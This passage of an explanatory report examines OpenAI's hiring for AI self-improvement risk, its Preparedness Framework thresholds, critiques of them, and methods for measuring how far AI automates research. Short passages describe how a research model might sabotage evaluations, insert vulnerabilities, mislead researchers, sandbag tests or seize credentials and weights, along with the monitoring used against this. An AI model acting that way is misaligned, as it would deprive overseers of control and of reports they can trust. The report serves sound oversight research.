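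The English-language NE Herald quoted the listing as asking for people who are "thoughtful, strategic, and capable of long-term technical foresight". That phrase appears in none of the surviving copies. Mint and NDTV, working from the same Business Insider report, both have "tasteful and strategic", as does OpenAI's later version of the listing. Translation probably didn't cause the error, because the preceding sentence in NE Herald matches OpenAI's text exactly. Somebody probably paraphrased an unfamiliar phrase and left the quotation marks in place. The paraphrase still fairly describes what OpenAI wanted.

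### What the coverage left out

None of the fourteen outlets mentioned the work on verifying compliance with future AI safety agreements. Mint and dev.ua give the same four tasks from Business Insider's report and omit this one, so Business Insider probably omitted it too, and outlets that relied on its report would not have learned of it there. The Bridge Chronicle also left it out, though it seems to have read the listing.

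The line about checking an agreement was arguably the most newsworthy in the advertisement. The other four areas concern OpenAI's own models and staff, while an agreement needs other parties. OpenAI was prepared to pay someone to build the technical means of checking one before any such agreement existed. It may have thought an agreement likely, or merely possible enough to justify a prototype. A reporter could have asked OpenAI which of these it believed and who the other parties would be.

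Reporters also left out the purpose of the measurement work, which was to guide OpenAI's investment in alignment and security. This omission made the work sound like a study of jobs. The Pioneer described it as "tracking how automation affects technical jobs", and NDTV described it as tracking how automation could begin to replace technical work inside the company. Kashmir Reader more accurately described it as measuring how much of OpenAI's work AI was already doing.

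NDTV also added a duty, building systems "to monitor unexpected AI behaviour", and Narayan repeated it two days later. OpenAI had mentioned monitors only for data poisoning, as an example of a project a researcher might choose. Shopifreaks published the most reliable short account, a three-sentence item with no errors, though it too omits verification.

### The OECD's "AI hazard"

The story also appeared in an automated monitor of AI dangers run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The monitor uses news reports to record incidents, in which AI has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. It filed the job advertisement as an "AI Hazard" on 24 May, under the title *OpenAI Offers High-Paying Role to Address Future AI Self-Improvement Risks* (OECD, 2026).

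According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the story involves AI systems and their development but describes no actual harm. The monitor classed it as a hazard because it discusses credible risks that could arise from AI development. A disclaimer on the page says the monitor's information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

The explanation confuses the subject of the job with the event being reported. Hiring someone to prepare for recursive self-improvement does not make harm more likely, though recursive self-improvement itself may well be hazardous. OpenAI's plan to automate its own research would have fitted the category better, but the entry's summary leaves it out, even though several of the news stories mentioned it. This matters to anyone who uses the database to compare companies, because a company can add to its own count of hazards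 by advertising for safety researchers.

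## Why was OpenAI hiring for this risk in spring 2026?

OpenAI was trying to automate its own research, and it expected to reach the first stage within months. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an "automated AI research intern", running on hundreds of thousands of chips, by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added in a post that Mint quoted, but he thought the public should know about it because the effects could be so large. Reporters wrote about the job listing about four months before the first deadline, which OpenAI later said it had met.

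Coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic had also improved over the previous six months at a pace that surprised the companies' own researchers, according to Mint. METR had written in March that AI agents would soon manage a "large fraction" of the software work that takes people days or weeks. Much AI research is work of this kind, so OpenAI had reason to prepare even if it doubted its own dates.

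Leaders of rival companies were making similar predictions. That same week, at Google's developer conference, Demis Hassabis said that humanity stood at the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI begins to improve itself and overtakes human intelligence. His phrase suggests that the approach to it has begun, but includes no date for reaching it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in May that he saw roughly a 60% chance of AI research and development going ahead without human involvement by the end of 2028, nine months after Altman's target.

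Altman, Hassabis and Clark all worked for companies competing to build the most capable AI. They could see progress that outsiders could not, but they also had a commercial interest in making it sound impressive.

### Preparing for a risk of its own making

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that self-improvement could bring useful capabilities sooner but could also make AI systems harder for people to control. OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will work on safety.

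OpenAI had a separate reason to prepare early. The framework calls for large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time AI can fully automate AI research. OpenAI reasoned that it would need to have made "significant progress" on these investments earlier, when AI was only beginning to accelerate that research. Under that plan, it had to hire people before the acceleration was obvious.

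Critics answer that a company that isn't sure it can control a technology should slow down. In a post on 22 May, METR's Elizabeth Barnes wrote that any reasonable civilization would be proceeding "much more slowly and carefully with AI". She was criticizing the whole field. A single company can reply that if it slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. That reply has some force, but every company can make it, and then nobody slows down. An agreement to slow down might work if companies could check that the others were keeping to it, which is presumably why OpenAI put verification in the listing.

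OpenAI later moved closer to the critics' position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had said it would make sense to pace development. They said this after test versions of their models got into other organisations' online platforms.

### The two thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability under the framework only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, it must be something nobody could have caused without advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

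Until April 2025, OpenAI included self-improvement in a broader risk category called "model autonomy". It then made self-improvement a separate category because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could be hard to track and its harmful effects hard to predict.

A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what the same researchers could do in 2024. At this level OpenAI requires tighter security controls, such as protection against model theft.

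That is less than it requires of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. Such a model also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely within the company. The self-improvement category has neither requirement. OpenAI may ask for a report on misalignment if the model can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, but that comes under a different part of the framework. A model could therefore speed up the work of every researcher at OpenAI without this category requiring any check for misalignment.

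Critical means that the model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two signs is enough:

- The leading indicator, meant to give early warning, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator, which confirms what has already happened, is a generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The company must be able to sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, cut to four weeks.

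OpenAI fears that its oversight could not keep up with research at that speed, so it commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The framework does not contain that standard. If OpenAI crossed the threshold before anyone had worked out what the safeguards should be, it would have to stop under its own rule. This gives it a practical reason to hire people to work on the problem early, including the ones it advertised for in May.

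### Would the halt come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold would take effect only after most of the danger had arrived. It rejects the leading indicator, a model that does AI research better than the best people, on the grounds that the warning would come too late to act on.

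The argument about the lagging indicator is based on arithmetic. If "several months" means six, then working at five times the 2024 pace for that long brings 5 × 6 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The pace also has to reach that level first. If it rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over two months, it would average three times and add 3 × 2 = 6 months. The total is 36 months, which matches the post's figure of roughly three years.

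The total depends heavily on these assumptions. A six-month climb would add 18 months of progress and bring the total to four years. If "several" meant three months and the climb took two, the total would be 21 months. The post also assumes that the pace stops rising at five times, though its author doubts this.

In OpenAI's own example, each generation takes four weeks and is as large an advance as o3 was on o1. At that pace, six generations would fit in six months, and OpenAI's staff would have four weeks to understand and test each one.

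OpenAI could answer that the High threshold exists to give earlier notice, but this is only partly convincing because High requires only security measures in this category. OpenAI might also act on the leading indicator well before research had run at five times the old pace for months. However, the framework describes that indicator only as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had passed it.

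According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic used a twofold threshold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. A company improving at that rate would be at Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's.

#### Can anyone measure a generation?

The LessWrong post's next objection is that the lagging indicator has no working definition, because OpenAI does not explain what counts as a generational improvement, how to compare progress between releases, or how long "several months" is. This is awkward for OpenAI because measurability is one of its own criteria for tracking a capability.

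Even the best-measured trends in AI are uncertain. The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how long it takes developers to halve the computing power needed for the same result in pre-training, the first stage of training a large model. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. Many recent gains have come from later stages of training, where measurement is worse. The post suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the margin of error.

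That is somewhat overstated. If the estimates of the 2024 pace and the present pace were each this uncertain, and their errors were independent, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2.2 to 11 times. OpenAI could tell that research had accelerated, but not whether the speed-up was threefold or fivefold, and the halt depends on that distinction.

#### Who decides?

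OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the LessWrong post calls independent evaluation the most important fix. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI brought in outside organisations, including the American and British governments' AI testing institutes, to examine its biological and cybersecurity capabilities. Another outside group, Apollo Research, tested the model for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test, but no outside group evaluated self-improvement.

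The objection still held in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes outside evaluations of biology, cybersecurity and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. It lists five tests of self-improvement but no outside evaluator for any of them. Outside evaluation is difficult in practice because some of these tests use OpenAI's confidential experiments and its own chips. But METR's work inside Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders examine this subject, even if it then redacts some of their findings.

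The LessWrong post also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, remain more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it met the last one. The clause is also poorly suited to self-improvement, because a rival could use a model to speed up its research for months without releasing it.

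As an alternative, the post proposes a single threshold. Development would halt once an independent body found that models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person two months. The author estimates that a good researcher needs two months, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts, but admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and may still be too permissive. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every three and a half months, as the post assumes, the world would have about two years to prepare.

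The main critic in the comments thought this was too lenient and wanted to stop immediately, because each new model makes a later pause harder. The person who replied agreed that stopping immediately would be ideal but argued that people are more likely to accept a future limit than one that applies today.

### How OpenAI has rated its models

Six months after the listing, OpenAI announced its first public release of a model at the High threshold, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated all three of the summer's models below that threshold, and GPT-6 Astra was also below it in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported its ratings the next day.

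| Model | System card | AI self-improvement | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Below High | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical |

OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier. This matters more in this category than in the others because a model can speed up research inside the company without being released.

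The tests show how close GPT-6 Astra had come to High capability. In one, OpenAI gave it 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 bugs, which was below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. In another, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution cut the training time by about 72%. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI cautioned that success at this small scale does not show that a model could design and carry out a full-sized training run.

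The other three tests covered writing fast code for OpenAI's chips, improving an already trained model within five hours, and solving 72 problems like those set in machine-learning competitions.

All five tests measure how well a model does a bounded task by itself, whereas OpenAI defines High by the model's effect on its whole research staff. A model might do well on every test and still save the staff little time if people had to check all its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the November system card, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the tests don't give a good picture on their own but are adequate when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. He was struck by a very large jump in the score for training a small language model. He also gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High.

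The November card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, also describes how such a model could do harm. It could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data, introduce vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate damage, but later compromise the safety measures on future models. Research agents might also get hold of credentials or a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stronger containment. Mowshowitz thought these measures had some value but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

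#### What a Critical rating has meant in practice

OpenAI has not rated any of these models Critical in self-improvement, but its handling of cybersecurity gives some idea of what it would do if it did. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Within five weeks it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity.

In between, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored all use in which the model could operate other software, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It paused any work that did not meet these requirements until the work complied. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI had also briefly paused training its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off their internet access.

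On this record, a Critical rating in self-improvement would probably cause a short interruption while OpenAI added safeguards. Those safeguards would be harder to choose than in cybersecurity, where a model can refuse to help a stranger break into a power station. In self-improvement, the main user is OpenAI, and the work it asks for is what creates the risk. Training the model to refuse would prevent OpenAI from using it for that work.

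### Weak and strong recursion

Some sceptics doubt that the kind of recursive self-improvement that worries people is happening. Naam argued that each round of improvement yields too little to sustain the next. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, argued in November 2026 that people were confusing what he called weak and strong recursion.

In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying new railways. Ball considers this a normal part of the history of technology and one of its most powerful forces. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened, even among people, since parents do not design better brains for their children.

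Ball found ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covered well-specified tasks, and he suspected that people usually specified them to meet goals that managers had set. He also questioned how much of the acceleration came from AI's growing skill. METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain it, but companies had also greatly increased the computing power they used to run models, including for research.

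The distinction is useful, but OpenAI's Critical threshold does not follow it. Full automation of research is strong recursion. But the lagging indicator measures only speed, and a company could reach five times the old pace with people still in charge. By Amdahl's law, people could still do up to a fifth of the original work if AI did the rest almost instantly. OpenAI's rule would then require a halt during what Ball would call weak recursion.

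There is a good case for counting speed, because the people who test models have the same trouble keeping up whether a human manager or a model set the research agenda. Ball accepts much of this. He wrote that weak recursion could bring faster progress within about a year than anyone had yet seen, and make the best systems considerably more dangerous in fields such as biomedicine and cryptography. He therefore supports independent evaluators inside the largest companies, incident disclosure and audits of safety practices. He also wants laws that keep people in real control of AI development.

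He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies also rely on AI for safety work. In November, however, EconoTimes reported on a complaint by California nonprofits against five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits asked the court to bar the development or deployment of more capable systems, and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them.

The May job still has a purpose if Ball is right, because a model that puts a hidden flaw into its successor is dangerous even when people set the goals. People are also less likely to notice the flaw if they review a shrinking share of the work.

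### Was the hire meant for investors?

IBTimes UK offered a commercial explanation. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion and was preparing to file for a public share sale as early as September. It was taking in about $2 billion a month but expected to lose $14 billion over the year. The outlet argued that investors and regulators were examining how AI companies manage risk, so a credible safety operation could help when OpenAI published its prospectus.

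A company about to sell shares has good reason to show that it takes its largest risks seriously, and hiring one more researcher is a cheap way to do it. The top salary in the listing was about one thirty-thousandth of OpenAI's expected annual loss. But a company worried about losing control of its models would hire the same researcher, so we can't tell from the hire alone which motive was stronger.

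The job's timing and handling are somewhat better evidence, mostly against the commercial explanation. OpenAI had made self-improvement its own category in April 2025 and set its automation targets that October, so the work followed from plans it had already published. It also seems to have rewritten an existing vacancy and posted it on job boards without any announcement, whereas a company trying to impress investors would probably have publicized the job.

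OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team about two months after the story appeared. On IBTimes UK's timetable, the company could have been only weeks from filing to go public, which makes it less likely that the team was there to reassure shareholders. OpenAI did not go public in 2026. Bloomberg reported in November that it had postponed its listing until the following year and was raising private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

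## How can a company measure how far AI has automated its own research?

In the May listing, OpenAI suggested that the new researcher could combine coding time horizon, spending on AI for internal coding, and staff surveys into one trend line. Time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, spending measures how much staff use it, and surveys measure how much they think it helps. None of them directly measures whether research is going faster, which determines how long OpenAI has to prepare.

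### Automation and acceleration

AI can take over most research work without speeding up research to the same degree. The American think tank IFP found good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation of AI research, but wrote that much less was understood about how much this would speed up the research.

Amdahl's law explains much of the gap. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster. That part now takes 8 hours and the other 20 are unchanged, so the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Staff could truthfully report that AI makes their usual tasks ten times faster, and a manager that AI does 80% of the work, but neither figure is the speed-up of the whole project.

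Making the AI even faster would help less than giving it more of the work. If it did its 80 hours of work a hundred times faster than people, rather than ten times, the project would still take 20.8 hours. If it instead did 90 of the hours at the original tenfold speed, the project would take 19. A company therefore learns more from tracking which work AI still can't do than from timing the work AI already does.

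The remaining work also takes up more of people's time, growing in this example from a fifth of the project to 71%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

### Coding time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. It is the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded, or an expert's estimate if there are no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. To find the time horizon, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's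 chance of success from the length of the task.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, an agent with a horizon of eight hours has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often misread it as the time the agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent's even chance of success on tasks as long as its horizon is also an average, and its chances on individual tasks vary. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about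 a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### How fast the horizon is growing

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates of the length of task that several models could do, measured by how long the task takes a programmer. The estimates were four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

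METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it published Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates based on more tasks. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019, but at 130.8 days for models released since 2023.

If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so small differences in *d* make a large difference to yearly growth. The table shows the yearly growth for four doubling times, and how long a 12-hour horizon would take to reach 160 hours, a working month.

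| Doubling time | Growth in one year | From 12 hours to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 3.3 times | 26 months |
| 196.5 days (new estimate, since 2019) | 3.6 times | 24 months |
| 130.8 days (new estimate, since 2023) | 6.9 times | 16 months |
| 3.5 months (the LessWrong post's assumption) | 10.8 times | 13 months |

The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, reaching 160 hours would take about 17 months from 5 hours, and between four and five months from 66. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

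The interval was so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. On 8 May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. OpenAI's listing appeared as new on a job board four days later, so the first measure it named was already becoming unreliable for the most capable models.

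Statistical choices matter less than this shortage of hard tasks. For example, METR (2026) found in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizon by 10–15%. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success but roughly on it at 80%. A company that looked only at the 50% figure could easily mistake noise for an acceleration.

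#### Do the tasks resemble research?

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored automatically, while much real work has none of these features. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks also involve no cooperation and seldom punish mistakes. METR accepts much of this. One study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

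Witkin also criticises the human times, which he says come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is more of a problem for the length of the horizons than for their trend. If every human time were double what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias changed with the length of the task, which is possible because METR has to estimate some of the times.

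He concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That may be fair for the whole economy, but OpenAI had a narrower purpose. Its technical staff do a lot of software engineering and machine learning, so METR's tasks are closer to their work than to most people's. But METR compares its agents to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace a day's work by someone who has spent two years on OpenAI's code.

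### Spending and use

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own use of AI, which Fortune (2026) called an "unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading company. In the same report, OpenAI declared that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern "according to our measurements", but it did not specify the threshold for success.

The most relevant evidence was how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty.

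These rates may overstate the agents' success, because OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and it is often hard to tell whether research has succeeded. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That fits OpenAI's description of an intern working "under human direction", but the description also covers tasks that take a person a few days, and OpenAI acknowledged that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

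#### What $600 a day buys

By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day, and a person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At the start of the year the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher for this purpose, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

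For comparison, the lowest salary in the May listing, $295,000, comes to about $1,130 per working day. The median researcher was therefore using AI worth about half that, and the heaviest users more than six times as much. However, OpenAI valued the use at the prices it charges outside customers, which presumably exceed its own costs.

Spending is useful because it reflects what people do rather than what they say. If researchers stopped finding agents helpful, many would presumably stop running them. But spending can change without any change in automation. It would halve if OpenAI halved its prices and nobody changed their habits, and it would rise if an agent wasted half its steps. Use was also growing at companies that do no AI research. Willison (2026), a programmer and widely read blogger, remarked that 2026 was the year coding with agents took off at OpenAI "like pretty much everyone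 else".

A company could learn more by comparing its research spending with the results. METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each.

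Agents had so far made only small contributions to the contest, and METR stressed that its estimate of what the human work cost was very uncertain. Still, the method suits OpenAI's purpose, because a company has a reason to hand over more of the work once agents can produce a given improvement for less money than people can. However, most research has no score as convenient as the contest's.

#### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

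OpenAI also added up how long its agents ran and divided the total into eight-hour workdays. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The 3.1 figure counts hours, so it does not mean that research was going 3.1 times as fast. An agent that spends a day on a bad idea adds as much to the figure as one that spends a day finding a serious bug. Researchers may also give agents work they would never have thought worth doing themselves. Counting hours can also understate what agents contribute, because an agent often does more in an hour than a person. OpenAI didn't publish a conversion rate between agent hours and human hours, and any single rate would be wrong for many tasks.

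Even if the hours were equally valuable, progress would not grow in proportion to labour, because research also needs computing power for experiments. People and agents together would supply 4.1 times the labour that people supplied alone. If progress grew with the square root of both labour and computing power, and computing power stayed the same, that extra labour would only about double progress. The square root is an illustrative assumption. Nobody knows the true relationship, which is one reason OpenAI can't turn agent-workdays into a speed-up.

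OpenAI was clear about this, writing that the overall pace of research would probably not match its measures of use.

#### What the agents were doing

To see which work agents were taking over, OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August. In January agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and by August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring more runs.

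High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. This is some evidence that people were still choosing the direction, which Anthropic's models were also bad at. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, and a decision to drop a project may need only one sentence, so agents could gain a lot of influence over planning before it showed up in the chart.

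Less formal evidence came from researchers asking their colleagues for less help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team cancelled its sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI didn't know of any other human-run channel they had moved to. Colleagues reported that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting, so AI had probably eased a bottleneck.

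Each active experimenter was also running more experiments, and the number per person in August 2026 was the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown considerably over the same period, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

The company also learned that tracking a single model can be misleading. On 7 August it put extra security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, and over the following week the computing power used for certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so tracking Astra alone would have exaggerated the decline in research.

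### Staff surveys

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy and covers work that isn't logged, but people often misjudge how much it helps.

In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI on each task. According to METR's summary, reproduced by the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts predicted a cut of 38–39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

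The result is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. When METR (2026) followed up the trial, it struggled to get a fair sample. Developers now expected more from AI, and METR found it was missing some of the tasks and people that AI would help most. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR concluded that its new estimate of the benefit was probably too low, and that the bias would get worse as models improved.

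OpenAI would have the same difficulty if it ran a trial on its own staff. The researchers it most needs to study run several agents all day, and they would lose the most from a week without them. METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) lists automated analysis of agents' transcripts as one alternative. A METR researcher had already tried this on 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff, to find an upper limit on how much agents could be helping.

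METR also returned to self-reports, surveying 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). They reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, though METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The survey asked about value because speed can be misleading when people use AI to do more tasks that matter less. For one question, respondents also estimated the effect a year earlier and a year ahead, which gives a rough trend but relies on memory and guesswork.

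Companies' own surveys can be much weaker. In an 8 May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

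By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work, with none on the rest, would only double the overall pace.

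#### Counting code instead

A company can also count what its staff produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it measured quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that an eightfold increase in code still implied a large gain in research output. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. As a simple illustration, if each 1% increase in code raises research output by a third of a percent, eight times the code gives twice the output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

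The weak point is code quality. An agent can easily write 300 lines where a careful programmer would have written 100, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how often that happened. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from spring 2026, gave a lower estimate, that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times faster at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

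### METR's study inside Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models are improving. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, spending on agents, and internal surveys. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also held about 15 interviews.

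METR relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated from this and other evidence that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

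METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, then on the simplest reading AI contributed 0.8 of the rise from 1 to 2, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. The staff METR interviewed said AI was mainly assisting people rather than doing research alone, though they saw signs that this could soon change.

In an earlier document, Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure by adding newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People who judge the pace of progress from public releases can therefore miss an acceleration that has already begun.

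#### Could more computing power explain it?

Companies keep training models with more computing power, which makes them better regardless of who does the research. The old trend already included steady growth in computing power, so that growth could explain an acceleration only if it had sped up. METR ruled that out for training.

Ball's objection about the computing power used to run models is harder to dismiss, because a company that buys ten times as many agent hours may progress faster even if its agents are no more capable. That progress would still come from using AI, but it would depend on a supply of chips that may not keep growing at the same rate. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would hold Anthropic back over the following year, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the study.

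The index could also overstate or understate progress. In its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR warns that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly in the earlier period, which would make the later one look better. On the other hand, the index had sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects.

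#### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted parts of the full report, which was about 100 pages long, but METR could still publish its conclusions and indicate which of them depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgment more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

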